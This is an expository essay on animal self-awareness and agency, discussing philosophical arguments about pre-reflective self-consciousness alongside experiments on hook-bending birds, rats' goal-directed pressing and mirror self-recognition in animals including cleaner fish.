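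Hurley also describes early results on whether chimps can take account of what others know, which bear on Davidson's claim about belief. In one test, a helper saw which of two boxes held food and left the room. Someone then swapped the boxes while the chimp watched. When the helper came back and pointed to the wrong box, chimps chose it, while children over five chose the other one. But when low-ranking chimps competed with dominant ones, they went more often for food that the dominant chimp had not seen anyone hide. Hurley suggests that chimps may be able to take account of what others have seen when competing for food but not when cooperating, though she calls this speculation.

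People, too, can reason well in some contexts and badly in others. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Between 90% and 95% of people get this wrong, including people trained in logic. They do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that testing it means looking for cheats. They could in principle reason in the same way about the letters and numbers. But if their reasons for checking on a cheat are their own, Sheba's reasons can also be her own even though she can't use them everywhere.

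Sterelny objects to the way Hurley describes such animals. Talk of beliefs, desires and reasons may have developed to help people understand one another, act together and assign responsibility. We do not have these needs with other animals, so there may be no point in applying such talk to them. He adds that if such talk does not accurately describe even how the human mind works, we should not expect it to fit the minds of other species.

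Hurley answers that many people have worked with animals far more than with strangers from distant cultures, and have found it useful to interpret the animals' behavior. People also want to understand historical and fictional characters they will never meet, so interpretation can be worthwhile without being useful. It also doesn't have to match how a brain is built, since we don't require that for humans. This is a good reply to the claim that interpreting animals is pointless, but it doesn't tell us when an interpretation is true. That matters more if we want to know whether Sheba has a point of view, and not only whether it is useful to suppose she does.

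### Birds that bend hooks

In *Practically Rational Animals* (2025), Hegarty rejects both the Kantian view that ties rationality to a concept of oneself and the critics' view that animals' rationality has nothing to do with self-consciousness. He argues that if some animals invent new means to their ends by reasoning, they are likely to be self-conscious in the minimal sense of having a non-conceptual self-representation.

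His examples are birds that bend hooks. The best known is Betty, a New Caledonian crow, whose behaviour Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002). The researchers put food in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical pipe and gave two crows a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty then bent the straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out the bucket.

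The researchers then repeated the test with only a straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with a straight wire. They excluded seven other trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and could not get it back. Betty had used ready-made hooks before but had never seen anyone bend one. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average. In a follow-up, *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she had to bend or straighten strips of aluminium, and she straightened the strip in four of the five trials that required it.

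Later evidence suggested that Betty may not have invented the technique. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) report watching 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the crows bent the stems. Most held the stem underfoot and bent it with the bill, but one wedged stems upright into holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Betty had grown up partly in the wild, so she might have been following a routine that her species already had. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood the task. They point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control task in which the wire did not need bending. If Betty had bent it anyway, that would have suggested a routine.

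Goffin's cockatoos are a better test, because they do not build nests from sticks and are not known to use tools habitually in the wild. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) gave 13 of them a choice between a pipe cleaner, which keeps its shape when bent, and a piece of string, which doesn't. In one task the birds had to bend a straight pipe cleaner to lift a basket of food out of a vertical tube. In the other they had to straighten a bent one to reach a piece of cashew in a horizontal tube. All of them had made straight stick tools before, but none had used hooks or bendable materials. Some birds practised with ready-made tools between tests, while a control group did not.

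| Birds | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betty | bend a wire | success in 9 of 10 valid trials |
| 4 rooks that had used ready-made hooks | bend a wire | 3 succeeded from their first trial, 1 from its fourth |
| 13 cockatoos | bend a pipe cleaner | 3 succeeded, 2 of them consistently |
| 13 cockatoos | straighten a pipe cleaner | 4 succeeded, 2 of them consistently |

No cockatoo solved either task on the first trial. The most interesting bird was Moneypenny, who was in the control group and had never handled a hook. She first succeeded in her ninth session and did so consistently from the sixteenth.

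Children failed the hook-bending task up to the age of five, and most did not succeed until they were eight. Five-year-olds use the word "I" fluently, so thinking of oneself is clearly not enough for inventing a hook. This is compatible with Hegarty's claim that inventors need a self-representation, but it means that a bird's failure to bend a hook is no evidence that the bird lacks a self-representation.

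### From an imagined hook to a represented self

In *Cocka-Tooling Around* (2026), Hegarty argues that Goffin's cockatoos are "individual innovators", meaning that they arrive at new solutions to some practical problems in thought. Taken together, his two papers suggest an argument like this:

1. The bird represents something that does not exist yet, such as a hook, and connects it with getting the food.
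2. Nothing else has made this connection for the bird.
3. To connect the imagined hook with the straight wire in front of it, the bird has to keep track of its body as its own, both in the present situation and in the possible one.
4. So it probably has a non-conceptual self-representation.

The second premise is directed against what Hegarty calls teleofunctionalist explanations, which attribute the connection to a process of selection. For example, evolution may have favoured crows that bent stems, or a bird may have repeated whatever happened to bring food. If such a process had matched the bird's action to its goal, the bird would not have needed to match them in thought.

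The evidence that cockatoos imagine the hook in advance is mixed. Laumer and colleagues doubt that Moneypenny succeeded through random fiddling and reward, because she had to do several things in the right order and only the last brought food. She also hardly touched the string, and in 73.5% of her successful trials she immediately turned the finished hook round and used the right end. In *Tool-related cognition in New Caledonian crows*, Bluff, Weir and colleagues (2007) sensibly suggest that the more contrived it is to explain a new behaviour by what an animal was previously rewarded for, the more plausible it is that the animal reasoned.

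However, Moneypenny had bent the pipe cleaner into hook-like shapes in seven of the eight sessions before her first success, and may have started bending it out of frustration. Laumer and colleagues say it is unclear whether she needed a mental representation of the tool. The straightening task is even weaker evidence, because the birds mostly straightened the pipe cleaner by forcing it into the tube. In another experiment, from *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin’s cockatoos*, 5 of 11 birds solved a problem that required two objects at once, and then suddenly became much faster. This suggests that they understood or memorised what to do once it had worked, but it doesn't show that they had worked it out beforehand.

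Suppose, though, that a cockatoo does imagine the hook. It is still not obvious that it must represent itself. It could have two representations:

- now: straight wire in the beak, basket out of reach
- possible: hooked wire in the beak, basket rising

The bird must not confuse the straight wire with the hook it could become, or it would go fishing with the straight wire. So it needs some way to mark one as actual and the other as possible. It does not seem to need a mark for whose beak is involved, because the beak is its own in both cases. Perry's hen could leave herself out of what she saw because the corn in front was always in front of her. A cockatoo that imagines only what *it* could do with a wire can leave itself out for the same reason.

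Hurley's account of how animals might plan supports this. The copy of a motor command that predicts the effects of a head turn could also run "off line", without any movement, to predict what would happen if the animal acted. Hurley points out that a creature that plans with such simulations must tell them apart from reality. If it also uses them to predict what others will do, it must tell itself apart from others. The hook task requires only the first distinction. If the copy does not represent the animal during a real head turn, there is no obvious reason why it would do so when run off line.

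Hegarty can reply that imagination is freer than perception. The hen can see corn only from where she is, but people can imagine a room from the far corner, or what it would be like to be somebody else. If their plans are to guide their own hands, they have to keep track of which imagined body is theirs. He compares the role of self-representation in the birds' innovations to the role that "I" plays in explaining human action, as when Perry realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack. He also draws on work in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, about the body's role in imagining. A bird that imagines using a hook has to imagine a pull that its own beak and neck could make, as well as picturing the hook.

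This reply would work for a bird that could imagine acting from more than one body, but the hook experiments provide no evidence that cockatoos can. A cockatoo's strength and reach could shape everything it imagines without the bird representing them as its own, much as a toad's ability to jump may shape how wide a gap looks to it. A better test would have a cockatoo make tools for two users, such as a short hook for itself and a longer one for a partner who has to reach from further away. A bird that got both right would have to keep track of which plan was for which body, and a self-representation would then be a natural explanation.

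Even if Hegarty's conclusion held only for innovators, it would mean that humans are not the only animals that can think beyond the here and now. He also suggests that self-consciousness may have emerged because it lets animals connect thoughts about how the world could be with thoughts about how it is.

On that account, self-representation came late, to animals that already had goals. Hegarty treats the cockatoos as a transition point, where evolutionary explanations of agency *begin* to break down. The rat that presses a lever for food, the tiger that has learned to stay downwind and perhaps Betty, if she was following a routine, are below that point. They all want things and adjust what they do to what they perceive, and so do cockatoos that never invent anything. Ten of the 13 cockatoos never bent a hook, but most of those ten picked up the materials and tried to push them into the tube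 a few times before losing interest. Even if they had no representation of themselves, they were trying to get the food.

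## The argument that all experience includes awareness of oneself

Many philosophers would say that every experience includes pre-reflective self-awareness, which is awareness of oneself that doesn't require thinking about oneself. A cockatoo can push a pipe cleaner into a tube without thinking about itself, but on this view it is already aware of itself if it sees the pipe cleaner or feels frustrated when the basket doesn't move.

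Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man is thinking about the cigarettes, not about himself or his counting, yet if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of counting all along, without attending to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, almost all the main figures in phenomenology agreed that experience involves this kind of awareness. The entry adds that every animal that experiences anything must then have it too. If so, a tiger that felt anything could not wholly lack self-awareness, and a point of view could exist without self-awareness only in something that felt nothing.

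### A regress of noticing

One argument for this view starts by supposing that people become aware of their experiences through further mental states:

1. Suppose that a toothache is conscious only if another state notices it.
2. If the state that notices it must also be conscious, a third state has to notice that one.
3. The third state then needs a fourth, and so on without end.
4. Nobody has infinitely many mental states whenever a tooth hurts, so a conscious toothache must already include awareness of itself.

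The regress stops at the second step if the state that notices the toothache can be unconscious. Phenomenologists reply that this explains nothing, because it is unclear why adding one unconscious state to another should make either of them conscious. That is a fair complaint, but their own view has a similar problem, because saying that experiences are aware of themselves by nature does not explain how they can be.

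Sartre's counting example is not conclusive either. Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, imagines asking someone absorbed in a novel whether the world is more than five minutes old. She would say "Of course" at once, but nobody would infer that she had been experiencing the age of the world in the background as she read. An immediate answer can show that she knew something without showing that it was part of her experience. Schear compares inferring otherwise to thinking that a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever one opens the door. Asking the man in Sartre's example what he is doing may likewise make him aware of himself for the first time since he started counting.

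Schear suggests that the man can answer so easily because he can think "I", which lets him know what he is doing without observing himself. If that is right, we can conclude nothing from his answer about animals that cannot think "I".

Pre-reflective self-awareness would be easier to understand if we could compare an experience that had it with one that lacked it. Schear describes a reader so caught up in a story that she forgets herself. Later that night she is tired, the words begin to swim, and she is faintly aware of herself struggling to read them. The contrast is easy to recognise, but Dan Zahavi, the best-known living defender of the phenomenologists' view, cannot use it to explain what he means by pre-reflective self-awareness, because he holds that the absorbed reader has it too.

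### What "for me" can mean

Zahavi often says that an experience is always "for me". Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, argues that philosophers who talk like this run together three different claims. Suppose that a woman, s, smells honeysuckle, and call her experience x. The letter R stands for a kind of felt awareness:

| Guillot's term | What she is aware of | Form |
|---|---|---|
| for-me-ness | her experience of the smell | R₁(s, x) |
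| me-ness | herself | R₂(s, s) |
| mineness | the fact that the experience is hers | R₃(s, [R₁(s, x)]) |

For-me-ness is hard to deny, because the woman feels her experience just by having it, and nobody else can feel it that way. But it does not follow that she is also aware of herself. When she sees a table, the table appears to her, and the table is what she is aware of. Her experience could likewise be present to her without her being aware of herself.

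Guillot finds that philosophers often move from one claim to another without noticing. For example, Kriegel and Zahavi hold that for-me-ness is a universal feature of experience. They point out that people can say what they are experiencing easily and without surprise, which suggests that they were already aware of the experience. But they then describe for-me-ness as the basis of first-person thoughts such as "I am smelling honeysuckle". Guillot objects that being aware of a smell might enable someone to report the smell, but a thought about herself seems to need something more. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry made a similar move when it described experience as "implicitly marked as *my* experience", which is mineness.

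Zahavi tries to close the gap by identifying the most basic kind of self with the way experiences are present to whoever has them. If the self is nothing more than this, anyone aware of an experience is thereby aware of a self. But this is a substantial theory of what selves are, and it conflicts with how people normally talk. A traveller who says she had a wonderful experience in Venice last year is talking about herself as someone who still exists after the experience has ended. Zahavi would need independent reasons for the theory before he could use it to show that all experience includes self-awareness.

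Guillot does think that normal human experience has all three features. When a woman strokes a cat, the feel of its fur immediately justifies her in judging that she exists and that the experience is hers. Guillot infers that the experience probably presents her, and her ownership of it, as well as the fur. But the feel of the fur could justify these judgements without presenting her or her ownership. If she can feel only her own experiences, she can safely conclude that any experience she feels is hers, just as Perry's hen can safely assume that the corn in front is in front of *her*.

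Some psychiatric patients describe experiences that seem to lack me-ness and mineness. In depersonalisation, which often accompanies severe depression, people feel detached from themselves. One patient said a pain felt like somebody else's. Another imagined life as a film and asked who was watching it. In the delusional form, Cotard syndrome, patients sometimes claim to be dead, and many are uncomfortable with the word "I"; one used "Madam Zero" instead. Patients with thought insertion, by contrast, use "I" normally, so Guillot suggests their experiences lack only mineness.

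All these patients can still report their pains and thoughts first-hand, which supports Guillot's claim that for-me-ness can occur without the other two features. But Gallagher and Zahavi (2023), in *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, mention another proposed explanation of thought insertion, that it involves an extra feeling of alienation rather than a missing sense of ownership or agency. Similarly, perhaps an ordinary pain does not feel like anyone's, and the patient whose pain felt like somebody else's had an added feeling of strangeness. Guillot claims only that the three features could occur separately, whether or not they do in these patients.

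### Strawson's thin subject

Galen Strawson accepts that an experience can lack any sense of "me" or "mine", but still thinks that all experience involves self-awareness. Strawson, in *Self-awareness*, starts from the claim that an experience must be an experience *for* someone or something. This subject can be very thin. It may last no longer than the experience, and it need not be anything over and above the experience. Strawson then argues roughly as follows:

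1. When a subject has an experience of red, having that experience is a property of the subject.
2. In having this property, the subject experiences it.
3. To experience a property that a thing currently has is to experience that thing.
4. So the subject experiences itself.

The second step does not require the subject to reflect, because for Strawson having an experience and experiencing it are the same thing. He thinks any further regress, in which the subject must also experience experiencing the experience, is harmless because these are all descriptions of one state. Jordan (2017) takes such regresses more seriously, and argues in *Representation and regress* that any theory on which an experience represents itself faces an endless series of contents.

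If the argument works, it applies even to a sea-snail that sees nothing but red, as long as there is something it is like to be a sea-snail. But it shows only that the snail is aware of something that is in fact itself. The same was true of the woman looking at the old photograph. Strawson could point out that she might have taken the child for somebody else, whereas the snail cannot be aware of any other subject in this way. He also remarks that a mirror can reflect things without knowing that it does. These are good reasons to think that the snail is present to itself in some sense, but not that it is aware of itself *as* itself, since being unable to mistake oneself for another is different from recognising oneself.

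If each experience guarantees only a subject that lasts as long as the experience does, that subject cannot explain much, either. A tiger smells, sees and hears many things during a hunt, so the hunt might involve thousands of subjects, and something else would have to make them one hunter.

### Rowlands on animals as persons

Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, takes from Locke the idea that a person needs a unified mental life. Like Hurley, he argues that the thought "these thoughts are all mine" cannot create this unity. He thinks the unity comes from pre-reflective self-awareness, which is built into each experience, and that many animals have this self-awareness and so are persons.

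He explains this kind of self-awareness with a dog that meets another dog for the second time. To react to it as a dog it knows, it needs a memory with the content "this is familiar". It does not need the memory "I have seen this dog before", which only a creature able to think about itself could have. But if the dog gained that ability, Rowlands argues, having the simpler memory would guarantee that it also had the more complex one, at least as something it was disposed to think. He turns this into a general test. A mental act involves pre-reflective self-awareness if:

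- its content does not represent the creature itself, and
- any creature that performed the act, and was able to think about itself, would also have a state with I-content, or be disposed to have one.

Seeing a chair as something to sit on passes this test. A chair is good for sitting on only if one's body is the right size and shape. Anyone who sees a chair as something to sit on, and who can think about herself, will be disposed to think "I can sit there."

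The test concerns what an animal *would* think if it had an ability it lacks, and it is unclear why this should make the animal aware of itself now. If the forager's stored distance and angle count as a mental act, the forager passes the test too, because it would be disposed to think "I am 2.2 metres from the food" if it could think about itself. The test seems to pick out states that a more sophisticated creature could use to learn about itself.

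Even if we accept the test, it does not give Rowlands the unity he needs. He points out that pre-reflective self-awareness is part of an experience, so we do not have to ask what joins it to that experience. But we still have to ask what joins one experience to another. Suppose one experience is of seeing a familiar dog and another is of hearing a whistle, and each includes an awareness of whoever is having it. One dog could be having both experiences, or two dogs could be having one each.

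Rowlands could appeal to his account of expectations. Someone who sees a book as a book expects to see its spine if she moves round it, and he thinks the same "I" figures in all these expectations. They do connect what she sees now with what she will see later, but they do so by affecting how she responds. If there is no spine, she will be surprised, while a stranger who expected nothing will not be. So her experiences, like the thoughts of Rovane's agents, seem to be joined by their influence on one another, not by an awareness of a self.

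### Awareness from a separate thought

Rosenthal agrees with the phenomenologists that a mental state is conscious only if one is aware of being in it. But in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, he holds that this awareness comes from a separate, "higher-order" thought that one is in the state. These thoughts are rarely conscious themselves, so they don't lead to an infinite regress of higher-order thoughts.

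A higher-order thought represents its owner as being in a certain state. If Rosenthal is right, an animal that cannot represent itself cannot feel anything, but it could still perceive and want things. Rosenthal thinks that what a mental state does for an animal depends on what the state represents, and that whether the state is conscious makes little or no difference. On this theory, a tiger without self-awareness could hunt from an organised point of view, but it would feel nothing while hunting.

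The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a theory of this kind. He argued that a creature has conscious experiences only if it can think about its own mental states, and that most animals cannot. Kaiser notes in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously* that the same reasoning rules out conscious experience in infants who have not yet learned to speak. Kaiser follows Zahavi in treating this as a sign that the theory is wrong.

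Rosenthal avoids this result by arguing that higher-order thoughts about sensations are common. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. No single sense can represent this connection, so the baby must have a simple thought that one type of sensation goes with another. Many animals also learn to connect what they see with what they hear, so their sensations are probably conscious too. Their thoughts are probably not conscious, because animals without language cannot become aware of their thoughts in the way Rosenthal thinks children do, which is by learning that when they are disposed to say something, they can describe themselves as thinking it.

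One objection is that the baby connects a face with a voice, not one sensation with another. Rosenthal replies that the baby has access to faces and voices only through the sensations they produce. But we can perceive things through sensations without representing the sensations, just as someone can read with glasses without thinking about the glasses. A baby can turn towards its mother's voice and expect to see her face without having any thoughts about its own hearing and seeing.

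Rosenthal also describes an experiment that may show conscious vision in monkeys. He does not trust complex behaviour as evidence of it, partly because of a monkey called Helen. After a surgeon removed her primary visual cortex, she learned to walk round obstacles and catch flies in mid-air. Similar damage causes blindsight in people, so Rosenthal concludes that Helen's vision was unconscious.

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested three macaques that had lost this part of the brain on the left side only, which affected the right half of their visual field. The monkeys touched a screen to show where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials, they could instead touch a place that meant "no stimulus". When a stimulus appeared on the affected side, they chose "no stimulus" whenever they could, but when that option was missing, they often touched the correct place. They never chose "no stimulus"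 for stimuli on the unaffected side. Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously.

This is better evidence than Helen's behaviour, because the experiment separates what the monkeys could detect from what they treated as seen. But a monkey that touches "no stimulus" might be reporting what is on the screen rather than what is in its own mind. It could do that by checking whether a visual signal was strong enough, without thinking about seeing. A phenomenologist could also agree that the monkeys saw consciously on their good side but deny that a separate thought made that seeing conscious. So the experiment may show which of the monkeys' perceptions were conscious without showing whether the monkeys represented themselves.

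### Reports of experience without a self

Some people who meditate, or who take large doses of psychedelic drugs such as LSD, later say that for a time they had no sense of self. They may describe brightness or calm but insist that nobody was there to see or feel it. If they are right, some experience does not include awareness of oneself.

These reports are evidence against the claim that every experience presents its subject, or presents itself as "mine", but they do not threaten every version of the view that experience always includes self-awareness. Strawson allows that someone in a "spiritually advanced" state might lose anything we would normally call a sense of self, and would still count her as pre-reflectively self-aware for as long as she was conscious. Zahavi could say that the brightness was still present to the meditator and to nobody else, though this defends only for-me-ness.

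This evidence is puzzling because it depends on memory. If nobody seemed to be there, how can the meditator remember being the one who saw the brightness? She could have added herself to the memory afterwards, so it doesn't show that she was aware of herself at the time. People can remember only their own experiences from the inside, so if she remembers the brightness that way, she can conclude that she saw it even if she was not aware of herself when she did. In *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*, Millière considers arguments that episodic memory depends on a self-consciousness present in all experience, and does not find them convincing.

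People could also easily miss a faint background awareness of themselves, or forget it after a few hours on a powerful drug. Their expectations may also affect what they report. A Buddhist who has been taught that there is no self may be more ready than other people to describe an experience as selfless. So these reports give us some reason to doubt that all experience includes me-ness, but they cannot settle the question.

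Reports of meditation are also weaker evidence about tigers, because someone deep in meditation is often sitting still with her eyes shut. Even if she has an experience with no sense of self, she may not be pursuing anything. Schear mentions athletes who report losing all sense of themselves at the height of a performance. These athletes are more like a hunting animal, because they are still perceiving, aiming and adjusting their movements. But an athlete who says that her self disappeared may only mean that she stopped thinking about how she was doing.

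### How far the dispute is about words

Almost everyone in this debate wants to allow that babies and many animals feel things. Hurley recognised that a theorist can allow this either by defining "self-consciousness" broadly enough to include them, or by reserving the term for creatures with a concept of themselves and denying that consciousness requires self-consciousness.

Hurley chose the wide use. For her, self-consciousness included the ability to keep track of one's own movements and the ability to form intentions using the information one is conscious of. A tiger that consciously smells a deer and sets off after it can form such intentions, whether or not it represents itself. Korsgaard also uses the term widely, and counts pleasure and pain as forms of self-consciousness. According to Kaiser, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker preferred the narrow use and described animals without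 language as merely conscious. In Baker's view, they perceive the world from a particular place but cannot conceive of themselves as themselves. Hurley and Baker could agree about everything in a tiger's mind and still disagree about whether to call the tiger self-conscious.

Millière argues that much of the wider debate is like this. The claim that consciousness involves self-consciousness might mean only that each conscious state contributes to what it is like to be its subject. That is plausible, but it follows from what people ordinarily mean by a conscious state, and calling it self-consciousness is misleading. The claim might instead mean that all experiences have a further felt quality in common. That would be a discovery, but Millière finds that the case for it rests on intuitions that not everyone shares.

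However, some of the disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "self-consciousness". Rosenthal and the phenomenologists disagree about whether an animal that could not think about its sensations would feel them. Guillot's distinctions also leave open whether a tiger that smells a deer is aware of anything besides the deer and the smell.

The wide use of "self-aware" helps us remember that self-awareness may come in degrees, but it also makes it easy to switch between two meanings in one argument. Suppose someone argues that every creature that feels anything is self-aware, that every self-aware creature can care about its own future, and that a sea snail that feels anything can therefore care about its own future. The first premise is plausible only if "self-aware" has its wide meaning, and the second only if it has its narrow one.

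## What animal experiments show about agency and self-recognition

It is harder to slip between wide and narrow uses of "self-aware" if each kind of self-awareness has its own name. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, distinguishes four types and looks for each one separately:

- Narrative identity is thinking of one's life as something like a story, with memories, relationships and plans. Children usually begin to have it at three or four.
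- Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, such as noticing that one is unsure.
- Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position among others, as when a monkey knows who outranks it.
- Bodily agential self-awareness is awareness of one's body as different from everything else, because one feels things in it and controls it directly.

DeGrazia thinks that animals cannot pursue goals without bodily agential self-awareness. A dog that runs to the dog door to fetch a bone from the yard remembers leaving it there, locates himself on a mental map and recognises that he can do something to get it. DeGrazia contrasts the dog with an imagined creature that automatically moves towards any food it smells when it needs to eat. It might feel hunger, but it has no model of itself in a wider world.

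Some animals may fall between these two cases, with goals but no model of themselves. To find out, we need separate tests for goals and self-awareness.

### A lever that brings unwanted food

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may just have a habit. Each reward could strengthen a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the sight of the lever is enough. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the difference:

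1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual method, which *Investigating habits* describes, is to follow the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer brought any food.

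The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

A habit would have survived the second step, because a link between a lever and a movement contains no information about what the movement brings. The third step left out the food. If pressing had still brought it, each press would have had an unpleasant result, which could have weakened even a habit. Without food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned at different times: that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty. The control group shows that illness alone does not explain the drop in pressing. In later tests, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

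Extended training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Adams later found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was unpleasant, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as if nothing had changed. Even the original rats did not stop completely. In a passage quoted by Butterfill, Dickinson suggests that their remaining presses were habitual, so one rat's pressing can be partly aimed at food and partly automatic.

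Experimenters can also make food less attractive by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed to earn one flavour of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to that flavour than after the same time with another.

Rats seem to need little knowledge of their own condition to pursue goals. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to get food pellets with one action and a sugar solution with another. When the experimenters then made them thirsty, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. A rat that could reason "I am thirsty, so a drink would be good for me now" would not have needed that experience.

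This suggests that rats learn what a food is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state, though it does not show that they are unaware of being thirsty. Similarly, the rats that associated sugar with nausea kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. Adams and Dickinson's rats could learn the food's new value before the test, because they encountered it several times while the aversion developed.

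These results are hard to reconcile with DeGrazia's claim about goals. To stop working for nasty food, a rat needs the information that pressing the lever brings the food and that the food is nasty, neither of which is about the rat. DeGrazia could reply that the rat must at least be aware that *it* can press the lever. But the rat, like Perry's hen, can act without representing itself.

DeGrazia also argues that a conscious intention would be useless to an animal that was not aware of having it. Yet the rat's goal is useful without that awareness, because it saves the rat from working for food it no longer wants. But the experiment cannot show whether the goal is conscious.

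### Goals in insects and fish

Most evidence that animals learn what their actions bring comes from rodents, primates and some birds. Experimenters have also tested how insects respond when a reward loses its value. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then smelled an odour just before receiving a drop of water. The day after four of these pairings, thirsty crickets preferred to explore near the odour, but crickets that had drunk their fill did not. Control experiments indicated that the crickets that had drunk could still smell and explore normally.

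When the crickets had four pairings a day for three days, they preferred the odour even when they weren't thirsty. Twelve pairings in one day did not make the response fully independent of thirst, so the gaps between sessions seem to matter. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to an odour once its reward has lost value.

The crickets were sensitive to a reward's current value, but they may not have been acting *in order to* get it, because the water came after the odour whatever they did. We would need to know whether crickets change their behaviour when their actions no longer bring water, unlike the rats that kept approaching food even when approaching it stopped it from coming.

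Bumblebees provide better evidence of goals, though from a different kind of test. *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (Bownds, 2026) describes an experiment by Bhambore and colleagues. The bees had learned that a blue ring on the floor, the "flower", meant a reward, and had been able to play with a ball. When the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, bees reached it by rolling the ball underneath, though they had not been trained to do this. According to Scientific American, the floor had several pits, and only one was in the right place. The bees could not reach the flower by standing on the floor or hovering.

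The bees succeeded even when they could not see the flower as they started to move the ball or while they were moving it, which suggests that they were not just pushing whenever the ball seemed to be getting closer to the flower. This control matters because bumblebees that pull strings for food seem to go by how the string looks, not by how pulling works. The bees also enjoy rolling balls, so it would help to test whether they stop once they are full or the sugar has turned bitter. Loukola, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* that the team does not claim that bees think like humans.

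The evidence for fish is weaker. In *Food or friends?*, Daggett, Brown and Brennan trained zebrafish to choose between blue and green. Eight fish worked for food and nine for a short animation of swimming fish. When the researchers swapped the rewards, both groups kept choosing correctly, but the fish that had worked for food became slower. The researchers infer that these fish had expected food. However, the fish received the animation after each correct choice, so they may have slowed simply because it was a weaker reward. In another experiment, zebrafish swam down a channel just as fast after their food got worse.

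Even an animal that catches prey may lack a single representation of its surroundings that guides all its actions. DeGrazia describes an experiment in which a researcher rewired a frog's nerves so that it snapped left at prey on its right and right at prey on its left. The frog still walked round obstacles normally, which suggests that frogs use one system to locate prey and another to locate obstacles. DeGrazia goes further and concludes that frogs may lack an integrated awareness of themselves and their surroundings.

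### Marks in a mirror

The best-known test of self-awareness checks whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, not whether it has goals. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published an experiment on four wild-born chimpanzees, which *Simian Selves* discusses. Once the chimpanzees were used to a mirror, they used it to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put a red mark on their faces, where they could not see it directly, smell it or feel it. They ignored the mark until they saw themselves in the mirror, and then touched it.

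According to Superinteressante's *O que é o “teste do espelho”*, Gallup defines self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, and accepts only humans, chimpanzees and orangutans as having clearly passed the mirror test. The psychologist Diana Reiss also accepts bonobos, gorillas, Asian elephants and magpies.

Reiss and colleagues have since shown four beluga whales a mirror and, as a control, a transparent surface (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*). Two of the whales behaved at the mirror as if they were examining themselves. The researchers gave these two both real marks and sham marks, which check whether an animal is reacting to being handled. One whale passed one of its series of mark tests, which is weak evidence that belugas can recognise themselves.

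The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, so a coloured mark that looks like a parasite gives it a reason to act. It can try to remove a mark on its throat by scraping against a surface. In early tests, researchers let the fish get used to a mirror for days before marking them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marking nine fish on the throat before the fish had ever seen a mirror.

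Seven of the nine cleaner fish were aggressive towards their reflections at first. Oliveau reports in *Cleaner fish display intelligence and self-awareness* that this lasted between 31 seconds and about 31 minutes. The fish then moved about while watching the reflection, as if to check whether it moved with them. Six tried to scrape off the mark within four hours, the first after about 20 minutes, according to HERBIVORE CLUB (2026) in *The Fish In The Mirror Knows Who They Are*.

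The researchers argue that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw the mirror, because they had so little time to acquire one from it. This seems plausible if a "sense of self" means some representation of where their own throats are. But Sogawa also suggests that the fish were quick because they had already noticed something unusual on their bodies. In that case, the test does not meet Gallup's condition that the animal can detect the mark only in the mirror. Perhaps the fish felt an irritation and the mirror merely prompted them to deal with it.

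Photographs provide some evidence that does not depend on feeling a mark. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* describes an experiment in which cleaner wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After using a mirror and passing the mark test, they were less aggressive towards photographs of themselves. They may have recognised themselves, or grown used to a face that they had seen for days and that had never hurt them.

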